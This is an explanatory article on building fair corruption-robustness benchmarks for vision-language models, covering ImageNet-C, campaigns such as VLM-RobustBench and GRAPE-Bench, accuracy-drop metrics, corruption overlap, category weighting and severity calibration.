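# Designing benchmarks that compare many vision-language models fairly under controlled image corruptions

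## What a corruption benchmark measures and how a large campaign is run

A corruption benchmark tests how well a computer vision system keeps working when its input gets worse. Researchers take images or videos with known correct answers, degrade them in defined ways (such as blur, noise, heavy compression or rotation), and compare a system's answers on the degraded copies and the originals. They developed the method for programs that sort photographs into categories, and have more recently applied it to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. A large campaign can test dozens of VLMs on the same corruptions, or a dozen VLMs on more than a hundred kinds and strengths of corruption, and usually ends by ranking the models.

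Most current VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. A connector converts these into a form that a language model can take in, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece from the converted tokens and the question. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes this layout and states that VLMs "inherit the brittleness of their visual encoders". Detail that the encoder loses never reaches the language model. But the language model can still guess from the wording of the question, which makes a VLM harder to test than a program that takes only the image as input.

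Degraded images are normal in use. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) lists rain, fog, snow, compression, blur, sensor noise in low light, and distortions from changes in viewpoint. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces 33 corruptions to seven steps between the scene and the model, including the camera, file encoding and transmission. The images in standard question sets are mostly free of these corruptions, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a badly scanned form or a photo taken through a wet windscreen.

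### ImageNet-C

The method took its present form with ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) presented in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the validation set of ImageNet, 50,000 photographs that each carry one of 1,000 category labels, and applied 15 corruptions to it in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
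- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five fixed strengths, called severity levels. One corruption at one severity level is a *setting*, so ImageNet-C has 75 settings of 50,000 photographs each, or 3.75 million images in total. Most of the corruptions have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost forms when ice crystals coat a lens. Real fog varies from picture to picture even at the same thickness, so Hendrycks and Dietterich gave every photograph its own fog cloud.

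They also drew a line between this kind of test and the better-known study of adversarial examples, images that an attacker has altered by tiny amounts to fool one particular system. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $c$ for a corruption drawn from a set $C$. Corruption robustness is then an average over the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

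whereas adversarial robustness is a minimum over all alterations $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

The minimum depends on $f$, so an attacker has to search for it again for each system. Because a corruption does not depend on $f$, anyone can make the damaged files once and test every system on them. A fair comparison depends on using the same files for every system.

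Hendrycks and Dietterich added the condition that the networks under test should not have been trained on the ImageNet-C images. They also added a summary score, the mean corruption error, which measures a system's errors relative to those of a reference model.

### One question from start to finish

Unlike a classifier, which returns one of a fixed list of labels, a VLM returns free text, so anyone adapting the method must supply a question, a prompt and a rule for reading the reply. Suppose the image shows a bus at a stop, the question is what number is on the bus, and the options are A (14), B (41), C (17) and D (71). The correct answer is C.

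First, the model gets the clean photograph with the question, the answer options and an instruction on how to reply. It replies that the bus is number 17, so the answer is C. A short program, the answer extractor, takes the letter C from this reply and compares it with the answer key, and the model scores 1. A second program then applies low-severity motion blur to the photograph. The text stays the same. This time the extractor finds D in the model's reply, and the model scores 0. The key still lists C, on the assumption that the number is legible despite the blur. The same steps follow for every other corruption setting, and some campaigns also test the model on the question without an image.

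Saxena and colleagues write the resulting scores out in full. Let $I_i$ be the image, $Q_i$ the question and $y_i$ the correct option of item $i$, with $N$ items in all. Let $M$ be the model and $g$ the extractor, and let the bracketed indicator equal 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. *Clean accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly on the unaltered images:

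$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g(M(I_i,Q_i))=y_i\big].$$

Accuracy in a setting, $\mathrm{Acc}_{k,s}$, has the same formula with the image after corruption $k$ at severity $s$ in place of $I_i$. The *accuracy drop* is the difference in percentage points:

$$\Delta_{k,s}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{k,s}.$$

The run without images gives the *no-image baseline*. Clean accuracy minus that baseline is the *visual gain*, an estimate of how much the model uses the picture. For example, Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on MMBench, a set of general questions about images, and measured a clean accuracy of 88.4%. The most harmful setting lowered its accuracy by 26.3 points, to 62.1%. Its visual gain was 48.2 points, so it answered about 40% of the questions correctly without the images. Its accuracy therefore has much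 less room to fall than the full 88.4 points.

The accuracy drop is a net figure. If corruption turns 100 of 869 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the drop is 80 answers, or 9.2 percentage points, although 120 answers changed. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built their benchmark, Bench-C, partly to study such changes.

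The drop in accuracy also differs from accuracy under corruption, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a video campaign, reports that Ovis2.5-9B lost 9.7 points to corruption and Qwen3.5-4B lost 10.2. Yet the Qwen model still answered 70.7% of the questions on corrupted videos correctly, against 65.4% for Ovis. Accuracy under corruption is the more useful measure for choosing a dashboard camera model, while the drop is more useful for studying how corruption affects models.

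### The campaigns

A campaign repeats the test in the bus example for every combination of model, question, corruption and severity level, producing a grid of 1s and 0s. Averaging over the questions reduces the grid to a smaller table, with one accuracy for each combination of model, corruption and severity level. Nearly every later score summarizes that table.

The running cases here are six campaigns from 2024 to 2026, with GRAPE-Bench as a late addition. Bench-C, VLM-RobustBench and GRAPE-Bench closely follow the pattern of the bus question, with multiple-choice questions and an answer key. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLLM-IC, which broadly follows the same pattern and divides its questions among 34 capabilities.

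The other three depart from the pattern. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents MMCBench, which has no answer key. The model captions a corrupted image, and the score is the similarity between that caption and the original image. The often-quoted figure of more than 100 models covers four tasks, including speech recognition and image generation, and only 39 of the models take an image as input and produce text.

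*MVTamperBench* (Agarwal, Panda and colleagues, 2024) altered one second in the middle of each video by dropping, masking, rotating or repeating it, or by replacing it with footage from elsewhere. Models then had to answer yes or no to whether the video showed signs of tampering. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) stays close to ImageNet-C. Its 58 vision models are mostly image classifiers that sort pictures into 16 classes, and the VLMs GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were tested on only a subset of the benchmark.

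| Campaign | Source | Date | Models | Corruptions | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCBench | Zhang and colleagues | January 2024 | over 100, of which 39 turn images into text | 29 for images, at two strengths | captioning, scored for consistency |
| MVTamperBench | Agarwal and colleagues | 2024 | 45 | 5 video alterations, at one strength | detecting tampering in 17,435 altered clips, 19 task categories |
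| LAION-C | Li and colleagues | June 2025 | 58, mostly classifiers, plus 2 VLMs on a subset | 6, at five levels | sorting images into 16 classes |
| MLLM-IC | Qiu and colleagues | October 2025 | 11 | 40, at five levels | questions on 34 capabilities |
| Bench-C | Sui and colleagues | 2025 | 13 | 19, at five levels | 849 multiple-choice questions |
| VLM-RobustBench | Saxena and colleagues | March 2026 | 11 | 49, in 133 settings | 1,401 multiple-choice questions from two sets |
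| GRAPE-Bench | He and colleagues | November 2026 | 23 with open weights | 12 for video | 32,523 multiple-choice questions |

Some of these figures differ between versions of the same paper. The March 2026 preprint of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 11 VLMs from four families (models from one developer that largely share a design and training recipe). The later conference version covers 15 VLMs from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

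### Many models or many settings

No campaign in the table is large in every direction, because the number of answers needed is the product of the models, questions and conditions. Saxena and colleagues ran each model on 1,401 questions under 135 conditions: the 133 settings, the clean images and no image. That makes 189,135 answers per model and about 2.1 million for 11 models, even after they cut both of their question sets to a fifth. The same design would need 8.5 million answers for the 45 models of MVTamperBench. Agarwal and colleagues could test that many because they used only five alterations at a single strength, which required some 785,000 answers on altered clips. LAION-C tested 58 models on roughly 131,000 images each, but these were classifiers, which produce a label in one pass and write no text. For a single VLM, Qiu and colleagues report a running time of 75 hours on eight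 graphics cards in the supplement to their paper, where they also offer a reduced set that takes about six hours.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (November 2026), Kim and Moon studied whether VLMs can predict their own accuracy, with image corruption as only part of the work. They gave a large set of 33 models, six of them proprietary, the same 12,855 questions with the same prompts. On four of their 13 kinds of visual task, they applied blur, JPEG compression, occlusion and noise at five levels each, and also lowered the resolution in steps.

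He and colleagues saved effort differently, by leaving most of the grid empty. Each group of three questions in GRAPE-Bench belongs to one video with one corruption, so the rain and snow questions concern different samples. Models can still be compared fairly because they all get the same questions for each corruption, but comparing corruptions is harder. If accuracy is lower in snow than in rain, the snow may be more harmful or its questions may be harder. The clean version of each video helps to separate these explanations, because harder questions also lower clean accuracy, but a full grid would do so more directly by using the same questions for both corruptions.

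A campaign that tests many models under few settings can show much about how models differ under those kinds of damage, but little about other kinds. Testing few models under many settings reveals each model's weak spots in detail, but 11 models from four families are weak evidence for any general claim about what makes a VLM robust. Which design is better depends on what the reader wants to know, and the number of models alone is a poor guide.

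### What a fair comparison requires

Every model has to get the same input, but two runs of the same random noise program produce different images, and one of them may obscure the digit that matters. The usual remedy is to fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) uses the seed $42+i$ for image number $i$, so every model receives the same degraded copy. Saxena and colleagues also fix a seed for each sample, and they keep the prompt and answer format constant across conditions. Otherwise, a drop in score could come from a change of wording.

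The task must also be the same, so results from MVTamperBench and VLM-RobustBench cannot simply be pooled, even though both are described as measuring robustness. A model might detect that a second of video has been turned upside down but fail to identify what happens in it. That model would do well in MVTamperBench and badly in a test built like VLM-RobustBench. A model that followed the action but reported no tampering would have the opposite results.

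The same scoring rule has to apply to all models and all conditions. *BRUCE* (2026), a test of seven VLMs on scientific questions, uses the same answer parser at every corruption level within a question set and deterministic decoding for all models. A uniform rule can still hide a difference in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues attribute MiniGPT v2's last place in their captioning table to its tendency to decline to caption corrupted images. For some uses, declining is the better response to an unreadable image, but a caption-similarity score gives no credit for it.

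The last requirement is that the conclusions stay within what the campaign can establish. A campaign that meets the other conditions can show that one model lost less performance than another on these questions under these corruptions. It does not by itself show why, because released models differ in many ways at once. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) points out that even within one series, the larger models may come with a different vision encoder, training data and training recipe. Each of these is a confound, meaning that it differs along with size and could explain the result instead. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's size and its score, and concluded that architecture and training contribute more. Their comparison supports the finding about size, at least for those 45 models and that task. But it did not vary architecture or training while holding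 the rest constant, so their conclusion about those two factors remains a conjecture.

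## Choosing which corruptions to include

Most benchmarks summarize a model's robustness as an average over their corruptions, so choosing which corruptions to include also determines how much weight each kind gets. ImageNet-C contains four kinds of blur but only one change of brightness, so in a plain average over its 15 corruptions, blur has 27% of the weight and brightness 7%. This is reasonable if the four blurs test different abilities. But if models that cope with motion blur nearly always cope with defocus blur too, the average counts much the same ability several times. *Overlap* is the degree to which robustness to one corruption correlates with robustness to another.

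### Measuring overlap

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured overlap in image classifiers by training networks on one corruption and testing them on another. For two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train three copies of one network with identical settings. Network $m_1$ sees some training images with $c_1$, network $m_2$ sees some with $c_2$, and the standard network sees only clean images.
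2. Test all three on clean images, on images with $c_1$ and on images with $c_2$.
3. Divide each network's accuracy under a corruption by its clean accuracy, which gives a robustness score $R_c^m=A_c/A_{\text{clean}}$.
4. Combine these into the overlapping score:

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

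Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the one being tested. Suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its clean accuracy under motion blur, a network trained on motion blur keeps 90%, and one trained on Gaussian noise keeps 60%. Training on noise gains 10 points and training on blur gains 40, so the fraction is 0.25. If the fraction in the other direction is 0.30, the score is their mean, 0.275. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 when training on either corruption gives no benefit on the other.

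For ImageNet-C, Laugros and colleagues had to train thirty networks, which took two weeks on one graphics card. They used two network designs and got very similar scores from both. The three noises overlapped strongly. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped considerably.

### Balance and coverage in ImageNet-C

To see whether this affects results, they put the eight corruptions with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) in one group and the other seven in another. They then tested a standard ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and four versions of it trained for robustness. The table gives errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

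| Network | Overlapping eight | Other seven | Border | Obstruction | Mean over the 15 | Mean over three equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 | 69.6 | 67.2 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| ANT3x3 | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 | 60.9 | 62.7 |

ANT3x3, whose training method is based on noise, gains 21 points on the overlapping group and only 5 on the rest. The other three networks gain about twice as much on the overlapping group as on the rest. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to developers judging their methods on ImageNet-C, and so favouring methods that helped with the corruptions that make up most of its score. Noise and blur may also be easier to train against. Either way, the average over all 15 corruptions overstates how broad the improvement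 is.

ImageNet-C does not cover every kind of corruption. Laugros and colleagues looked for corruptions that did not overlap with any of its 15, and found two. Borders add a uniform frame around the image, and obstructions place a uniform square somewhere in it. ANT3x3, SIN+IN and DeepAugment all do worse than the standard network on both. AugMix does slightly better than the standard network on borders and equally well on obstructions.

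These two omissions change the ranking. On ImageNet-C alone, AugMix ranks third among the four robust networks. If the three groups (the overlapping eight, the other seven and the two masking corruptions) are weighted equally, AugMix overtakes ANT3x3 and nearly matches DeepAugment.

### From overlap to categories

In a follow-up study, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), the same researchers computed overlapping scores for every pair among 40 candidate corruptions, then grouped corruptions that had similar patterns of overlap with the whole list. Five of the six resulting categories are easy to interpret: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour. The sixth is a mixture whose members overlap little.

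They checked the categories on 21 existing classifiers that varied in design and training. For each pair of corruptions, they correlated the accuracy drops across the 21 models. The mean correlation was 0.67 for pairs within a category and 0.10 for pairs from different categories. So the categories, which came from training experiments on one small network, also describe how quite different networks fail.

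They also tested whether a balanced list better predicts robustness to natural shifts, where test images differ from the training images without artificial corruption. They drew 1,000 random lists for each of several designs and correlated the models' drops on each list with their drops on five natural test sets. The last column gives the results for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, a related benchmark of slightly altered image sequences, with the lower result first.

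| Natural test set | 2 categories, 3 corruptions each | 6 categories, 1 each | 6 categories, 3 each | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photos that standard networks get wrong) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56, 0.64 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.44, 0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51, 0.64 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photos, collected like ImageNet) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86, 0.92 |
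| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81, 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65, 0.70 |

The first two designs both have six corruptions, and the one with more categories predicts better on all five test sets. Balance across categories also helps. When Laugros and colleagues made lists of 12 corruptions increasingly uneven while keeping all six categories, the mean correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Including more corruptions has a separate benefit, since three per category predict better than one. Corruptions in the same category overlap only partly, so a second or third still adds information. This is a reason to relax their earlier paper's suggestion to add a corruption only if it overlaps with nothing already on the list.

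Both older benchmarks predict better than the new lists on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, by a wide margin on ImageNet-V2. The new lists do better in the bottom row, but that row is a mean that counts all five test sets equally, and two of the five consist of artworks and drawings. For someone interested in ordinary photographs, these results are no reason to abandon ImageNet-C. They do support the narrower point that, at equal size, a list with more categories predicts better.

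### A cheaper substitute for vision-language models

Training a fresh VLM for every corruption would be far too expensive. But a campaign that has already tested many models can calculate overlap as in the check on 21 classifiers. If $\Delta_{m,a}$ is the accuracy drop of model $m$ under corruption $a$, averaged over severity levels, the overlap of corruptions $a$ and $b$ is the correlation across models:

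$$r_{ab}=\operatorname{corr}_m(\Delta_{m,a},\Delta_{m,b}).$$

Correlations between corruptions should be calculated from each model's drop in accuracy, because accuracy under corruption also reflects how well the model does on clean images. In R-Bench, Li and colleagues grouped distortions by where they occur among seven steps from scene to model, then correlated 20 models' scores between steps. The rank correlations were all between 0.62 and 0.93, but some of that agreement must come from strong models scoring well at every step.

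The substitute works poorly when the models come from few families. At high severity in VLM-RobustBench, Gemma and InternVL models lose 11 to 13 points to both shot noise and pixelation, while Qwen and Molmo models lose 5 to 8. The correlation of 0.93 across the four family averages is weak evidence of overlap, because with only four independent points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Testing more sizes of Qwen would add little independent evidence, because related models share encoders and training data. A simple safeguard is to recalculate the correlations with each family left out in turn.

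Low correlations also need careful interpretation. Upsampling and elastic distortion are the two most harmful corruptions in the same benchmark, and the score drops they cause at high severity have a correlation of about −0.04 across its nine main models. The two corruptions may expose independent weaknesses, but the correlation could also be low because the models differ by only a few points on each, and random error in scores from 869 questions pulls it towards zero.

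Another way to choose corruptions is to run a pilot study. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tried 18 corruptions on six VLMs that had to read and reason about text in images. They rated each corruption on how much it reduced accuracy, how far it separated the models, and how steadily the harm grew with severity. They rejected pixelation, the most harmful corruption, because it made the text unreadable. Their final five were glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow.

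The pilot was small, with 100 questions and six models, four of them Qwen. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, each of the five corruptions was chosen in between 44% and 98% of runs. The measure of separation is also sensitive to chance, since even equally robust models would differ somewhat on 100 questions. Frost reduced accuracy by an average of only 2% relative to clean images, yet the share of clean accuracy that models kept differed by an average of 17 percentage points between pairs. The selection also left out all three kinds of noise, although shot noise separated the models about as well as glass blur did. A list chosen this way is tuned to the pilot models' weaknesses, and its average accuracy drop does not estimate the drop from a typical corruption.

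### Weighting by corruption or by category

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, has 42 graded corruptions (those with several severity levels) in nine categories: colour and tone (10), blur, weather, geometric and resolution (5 each), noise (4), occlusion (3), additions such as watermarks and borders (3), and digital (2). It also has seven on-off changes, such as flips and colour inversion. In a plain average over the graded corruptions, colour and tone get 24% of the weight, five times as much as JPEG compression and pixelation together. Several of the ten look redundant. For instance, lowering brightness and raising gamma both darken the image. The benchmark also lists two more tone changes, posterizing and solarizing, under resolution.

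Let category $j$ contain $n_j$ corruptions with a mean accuracy drop of $d_j$, and let there be $J$ categories. The two averages are

$$\bar\Delta_{\text{corruption}}=\frac{\sum_j n_j d_j}{\sum_j n_j},\qquad \bar\Delta_{\text{category}}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j d_j.$$

Take just the ten colour corruptions and the five geometric ones, with two invented models:

| | Mean drop, colour (10) | Mean drop, geometric (5) | Equal weight per corruption | Equal weight per category |
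|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 12 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Model B | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Model A is more robust by the first average and model B by the second, on identical data.

Changing the weighting can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't always. Saxena and colleagues publish the mean corruption error for each category, and on MMBench their nine models keep the same order under both weightings. That score counts all errors, including those a model also makes on clean images, so a model with high clean accuracy tends to lead in every category. Clean accuracy does not stabilize rankings by accuracy drop in this way.

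Weighting each category equally is also a judgment, because it depends on how someone chose to group the corruptions. For a known use, the best weights match how often each kind of damage occurs in that use. Images from a receipt scanner, for example, show blur and creases far more often than snow. A general benchmark has no such frequencies, so it should publish the score for each category and let readers apply their own weights.

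*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) groups corruptions into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital), picks one corruption per image within each family, and reports each family separately. This requires only four runs per severity level, however many corruptions a family contains. At the highest level, the baseline Qwen2.5-VL model's accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 81.8% to about 34% under both noise and blur, but only to 70.9% under weather, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Corruptions within a family are hard to compare, however, because each is applied to different images.

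### The most harmful corruptions

The largest losses in VLM-RobustBench come from a few corruptions that move or resample pixels. Upsampling enlarges the image and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, elastic distortion warps it locally, and zoom blur imitates a lens that zooms during the exposure. The table gives the mean accuracy drop on MMBench at high severity, in percentage points.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
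|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.4 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |

High-severity JPEG compression, by contrast, lowers the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. In the later version with 15 models, Saxena and colleagues again found the largest drops under upsampling and elastic distortion. Even low-severity glass blur lowers scores by about 8 points, so severity level alone does not explain the size of the drop.

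A corruption can lower scores sharply without helping much to compare models. Elastic distortion lowers every family's score by about 25 points, with a spread of only 3 points between families. Shot noise does less damage, but its spread is nearly 8 points, so it distinguishes the families better. A list needs corruptions like elastic distortion to expose common weaknesses and corruptions like shot noise to compare models.

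A benchmark without spatial changes would make models look much more robust. Saxena and colleagues call a drop of more than 10 points catastrophic, and nine spatial or resampling corruptions account for 65.5% of such drops on MMBench and all of them on MMMU-Pro, a harder question set that depends more on reasoning. Without those nine, Qwen3-VL-4B's largest drop among the graded corruptions on MMBench would be 8.3 points instead of 26.3.

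"Spatial" is nevertheless too broad to be one category. The nine come from four categories in the benchmark's own taxonomy, and rotation and shear are not among the five worst high-severity corruptions for any of the nine main models on MMBench. Qiu and colleagues found that geometric changes to the whole image were the mildest of their nine groups. On their reduced question set, these changes lowered the average accuracy of 11 models from 65.0% to 63.9%. Local changes of shape lowered it to 59.3%, and blur to 55.1%. A list with rotation as its only spatial change would therefore miss most of the harm that spatial corruptions cause.

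The upsampling loss is also large enough to warrant checking the images themselves. Enlargement alone removes no detail, but if a program crops the enlarged image back to its original size, the object in question may fall outside the frame. A wrong answer would then be little evidence of poor robustness.

### Single, real and mixed corruptions

R-Bench draws its corruptions from the whole path between scene and model but applies them one at a time. The corruptions in the first two steps, such as poor lighting, a shaking camera or an obstacle in front of the lens, are real. The researchers photographed the scene again under worse conditions, whereas most benchmarks alter a finished image file. The benchmark is still used to test models, including *Robust-U1* (2026), which tries to restore a damaged image before answering.

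Li and colleagues report that these real corruptions hurt models most, and suggest that developers had trained their models on software-made damage but not on this kind. But these corruptions may simply make the questions harder for anyone, which would explain at least part of the effect. Five volunteers who answered the same questions also scored lowest on the first two steps. GPT-4o trailed them there by only 0.05 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 on decoding errors, which change brightness and saturation. GPT-4o is particularly weak on some real corruptions, though. It trailed the volunteers by 0.10, more than on any other group or step, on very bright or dark scenes, obstacles and camera shake, which R-Bench also scores together as one group.

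How well software imitates real image corruptions is still uncertain. Qiu and colleagues compared real and artificial motion blur on 4,913 photographs, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. The distance was 15.9 between real and artificial blur, and 22.9 between real blur and the sharp originals. The artificial blur was therefore closer to real blur than the sharp images were, but still far from identical to it, and the test covered only one corruption.

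Real images often have several kinds of damage at once. Testing every combination is impractical because the 42 graded corruptions in VLM-RobustBench form 861 pairs, or 7,749 settings with three severity levels each, even before the order is varied. Order matters because blur smooths out noise that is already there but not noise added later. *ChEF* (2023), a general framework for testing VLMs, avoids testing every combination by applying a random sequence of corruptions at random severity levels to each sample. It also corrupts the question text. This produces a single score for messy input with a practical amount of computation, but a low score can't be traced to a particular corruption, or even to the image or the text.

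A practical compromise is to run the single corruptions for diagnosis and add a few fixed chains from the intended use, such as motion blur, then sensor noise, then JPEG compression. Comparing the drop for a chain with the sum of the drops for its individual corruptions shows whether they interact. If blur alone lowers the score by 3 points, noise by 2 and compression by 1, but the chain lowers it by 15, the single tests have missed most of the drop.

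## Setting how strong each corruption is

Benchmark designers usually give corruption strengths shared labels, such as "level 3" or "high", but the quantities behind the labels have no common unit. In VLM-RobustBench, "high" means a radius of 2.5 pixels for Gaussian blur, a standard deviation of 0.10 for Gaussian noise (with pixel values from 0 to 1), a quality setting of 20 for JPEG compression and an angle of 30 degrees for rotation. An average over all corruptions at the high level therefore depends on which setting the designers chose as "high" for each one. The effect of a setting can also depend on image size, since a blur of 2.5 pixels does more damage to a small image than to a large one.

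Saxena and colleagues' results for two Qwen3-VL models show how this can affect a ranking. Between the middle and high levels, the enlargement from upsampling increases from 3 times to 6 times, and the strength parameter of elastic distortion increases from 80 to 180. The table gives the mean drop in MMBench accuracy over these two corruptions, in percentage points.

| Upsampling | Elastic distortion | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
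|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (mid) | 80 (mid) | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| 6 times (high) | 180 (high) | 26.1 | 26.3 |
| 3 times (mid) | 180 (high) | 19.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 times (high) | 80 (mid) | 16.0 | 17.8 |

If the designers had set "high" enlargement to threefold and left elastic distortion as it was, the larger model would lead by 2 points at that level. If they had instead set "high" elastic distortion to a strength of 80, the smaller model would lead by almost as much. Gaps this small could be due to chance, but the same reversal can happen with larger gaps.

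### Four ways to set the levels

The simplest method is to judge strength by eye. Saxena and colleagues chose three values for each corruption, from mild to strong degradation. If the designers judged well, this puts the levels of each corruption in order, but whether high blur is as strong as high noise is still a subjective judgment.

An image-quality measure replaces opinion with a calculation. One of the oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the mean squared difference between the original and altered pixels. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

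$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

and a lower value means a larger change. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 has a mean squared error of about 0.01, which gives 20 decibels. Darkening a mid-grey image to a tenth of its brightness gives 6.9 decibels, so by this measure it is far more severe. To match the noise, the darkened image would have to keep 80% of its brightness, a change that few viewers would mind. Other measures follow human judgments of quality more closely, but a score for the whole image still cannot reveal whether the detail that a question asks about has survived. A small smudge over the number on a bus barely changes the score and makes the question unanswerable.

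Human performance is a more direct test of whether the answer is still visible. For LAION-C, Li and colleagues followed psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, and tuned each distortion's five levels so that performance ranged from near-perfect to chance (6.25% with 16 classes). In the lab, 19 university students sat in a dark room and saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds. They then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for good scores. Each person completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. If these were spread evenly over the six distortions and five levels, there would be 380 trials per setting.

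Level 5 can mean different things for different distortions in LAION-C, because Li and colleagues required either people or a standard classifier, ViT-B, to fall to chance at that level. The best model far outperformed the best person when they pasted patches of other images over the picture, but people beat every model at level 5 when they redrew the picture as bent vertical lines.

Failure at the top level also does not prove that the image has lost the information. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large classifier on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on pasted patches.

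*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) ties severity to perceived quality on a continuous scale instead of a few steps. Over the full range, the robustness gap between people and networks was larger than earlier tests had detected, especially for blur, and estimates based on too little of the range could be biased. The study also identified groups of corruptions that affect human perception similarly, which reduces the number of human tests a benchmark needs. However, it covers only object recognition, and a calibration for one task may not suit another, since a blur that leaves a bus easy to recognize can make its route number unreadable.

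The easiest way to equalize corruptions is to strengthen each one until a reference model loses a fixed amount, say 13 points. However, this makes the reference model's own weaknesses part of the scale. With Gemma 3 as the reference, high-severity shot noise and zoom blur in VLM-RobustBench would count as about equally strong, although the blur lowers Qwen3-VL's score about twice as much as the noise does.

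*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) suggests that this problem is general. The study looks for the smallest image change that a VLM detects, using more than 489,000 images made from about 21,000 originals. These thresholds are less consistent across models than across people, and they depend more on the task. Human performance is therefore the better anchor for comparing models because it favours none of the models being tested, but it is also the most expensive to measure.

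### Mild glass blur and strong darkening

Low-severity glass blur lowers MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points across nine models, while high-severity darkening, which leaves a tenth of the original brightness, lowers them by only 1.6. Another table in the same paper lists the loss from darkening as 4.0 points for the Qwen models. That figure is probably a mistake, because only about 3% of those models' answers changed from right to wrong. Either way, darkening lowers scores less than glass blur does.

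Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the vision encoder, which reads an image in small patches. Glass blur disturbs the arrangement of pixels within the patches, whereas darkening preserves it. They did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the stranger result that glass blur does less harm as its level rises. The drop shrinks from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points for Qwen3-VL, and from 10.7 to 8.2 to 5.5 for Gemma 3.

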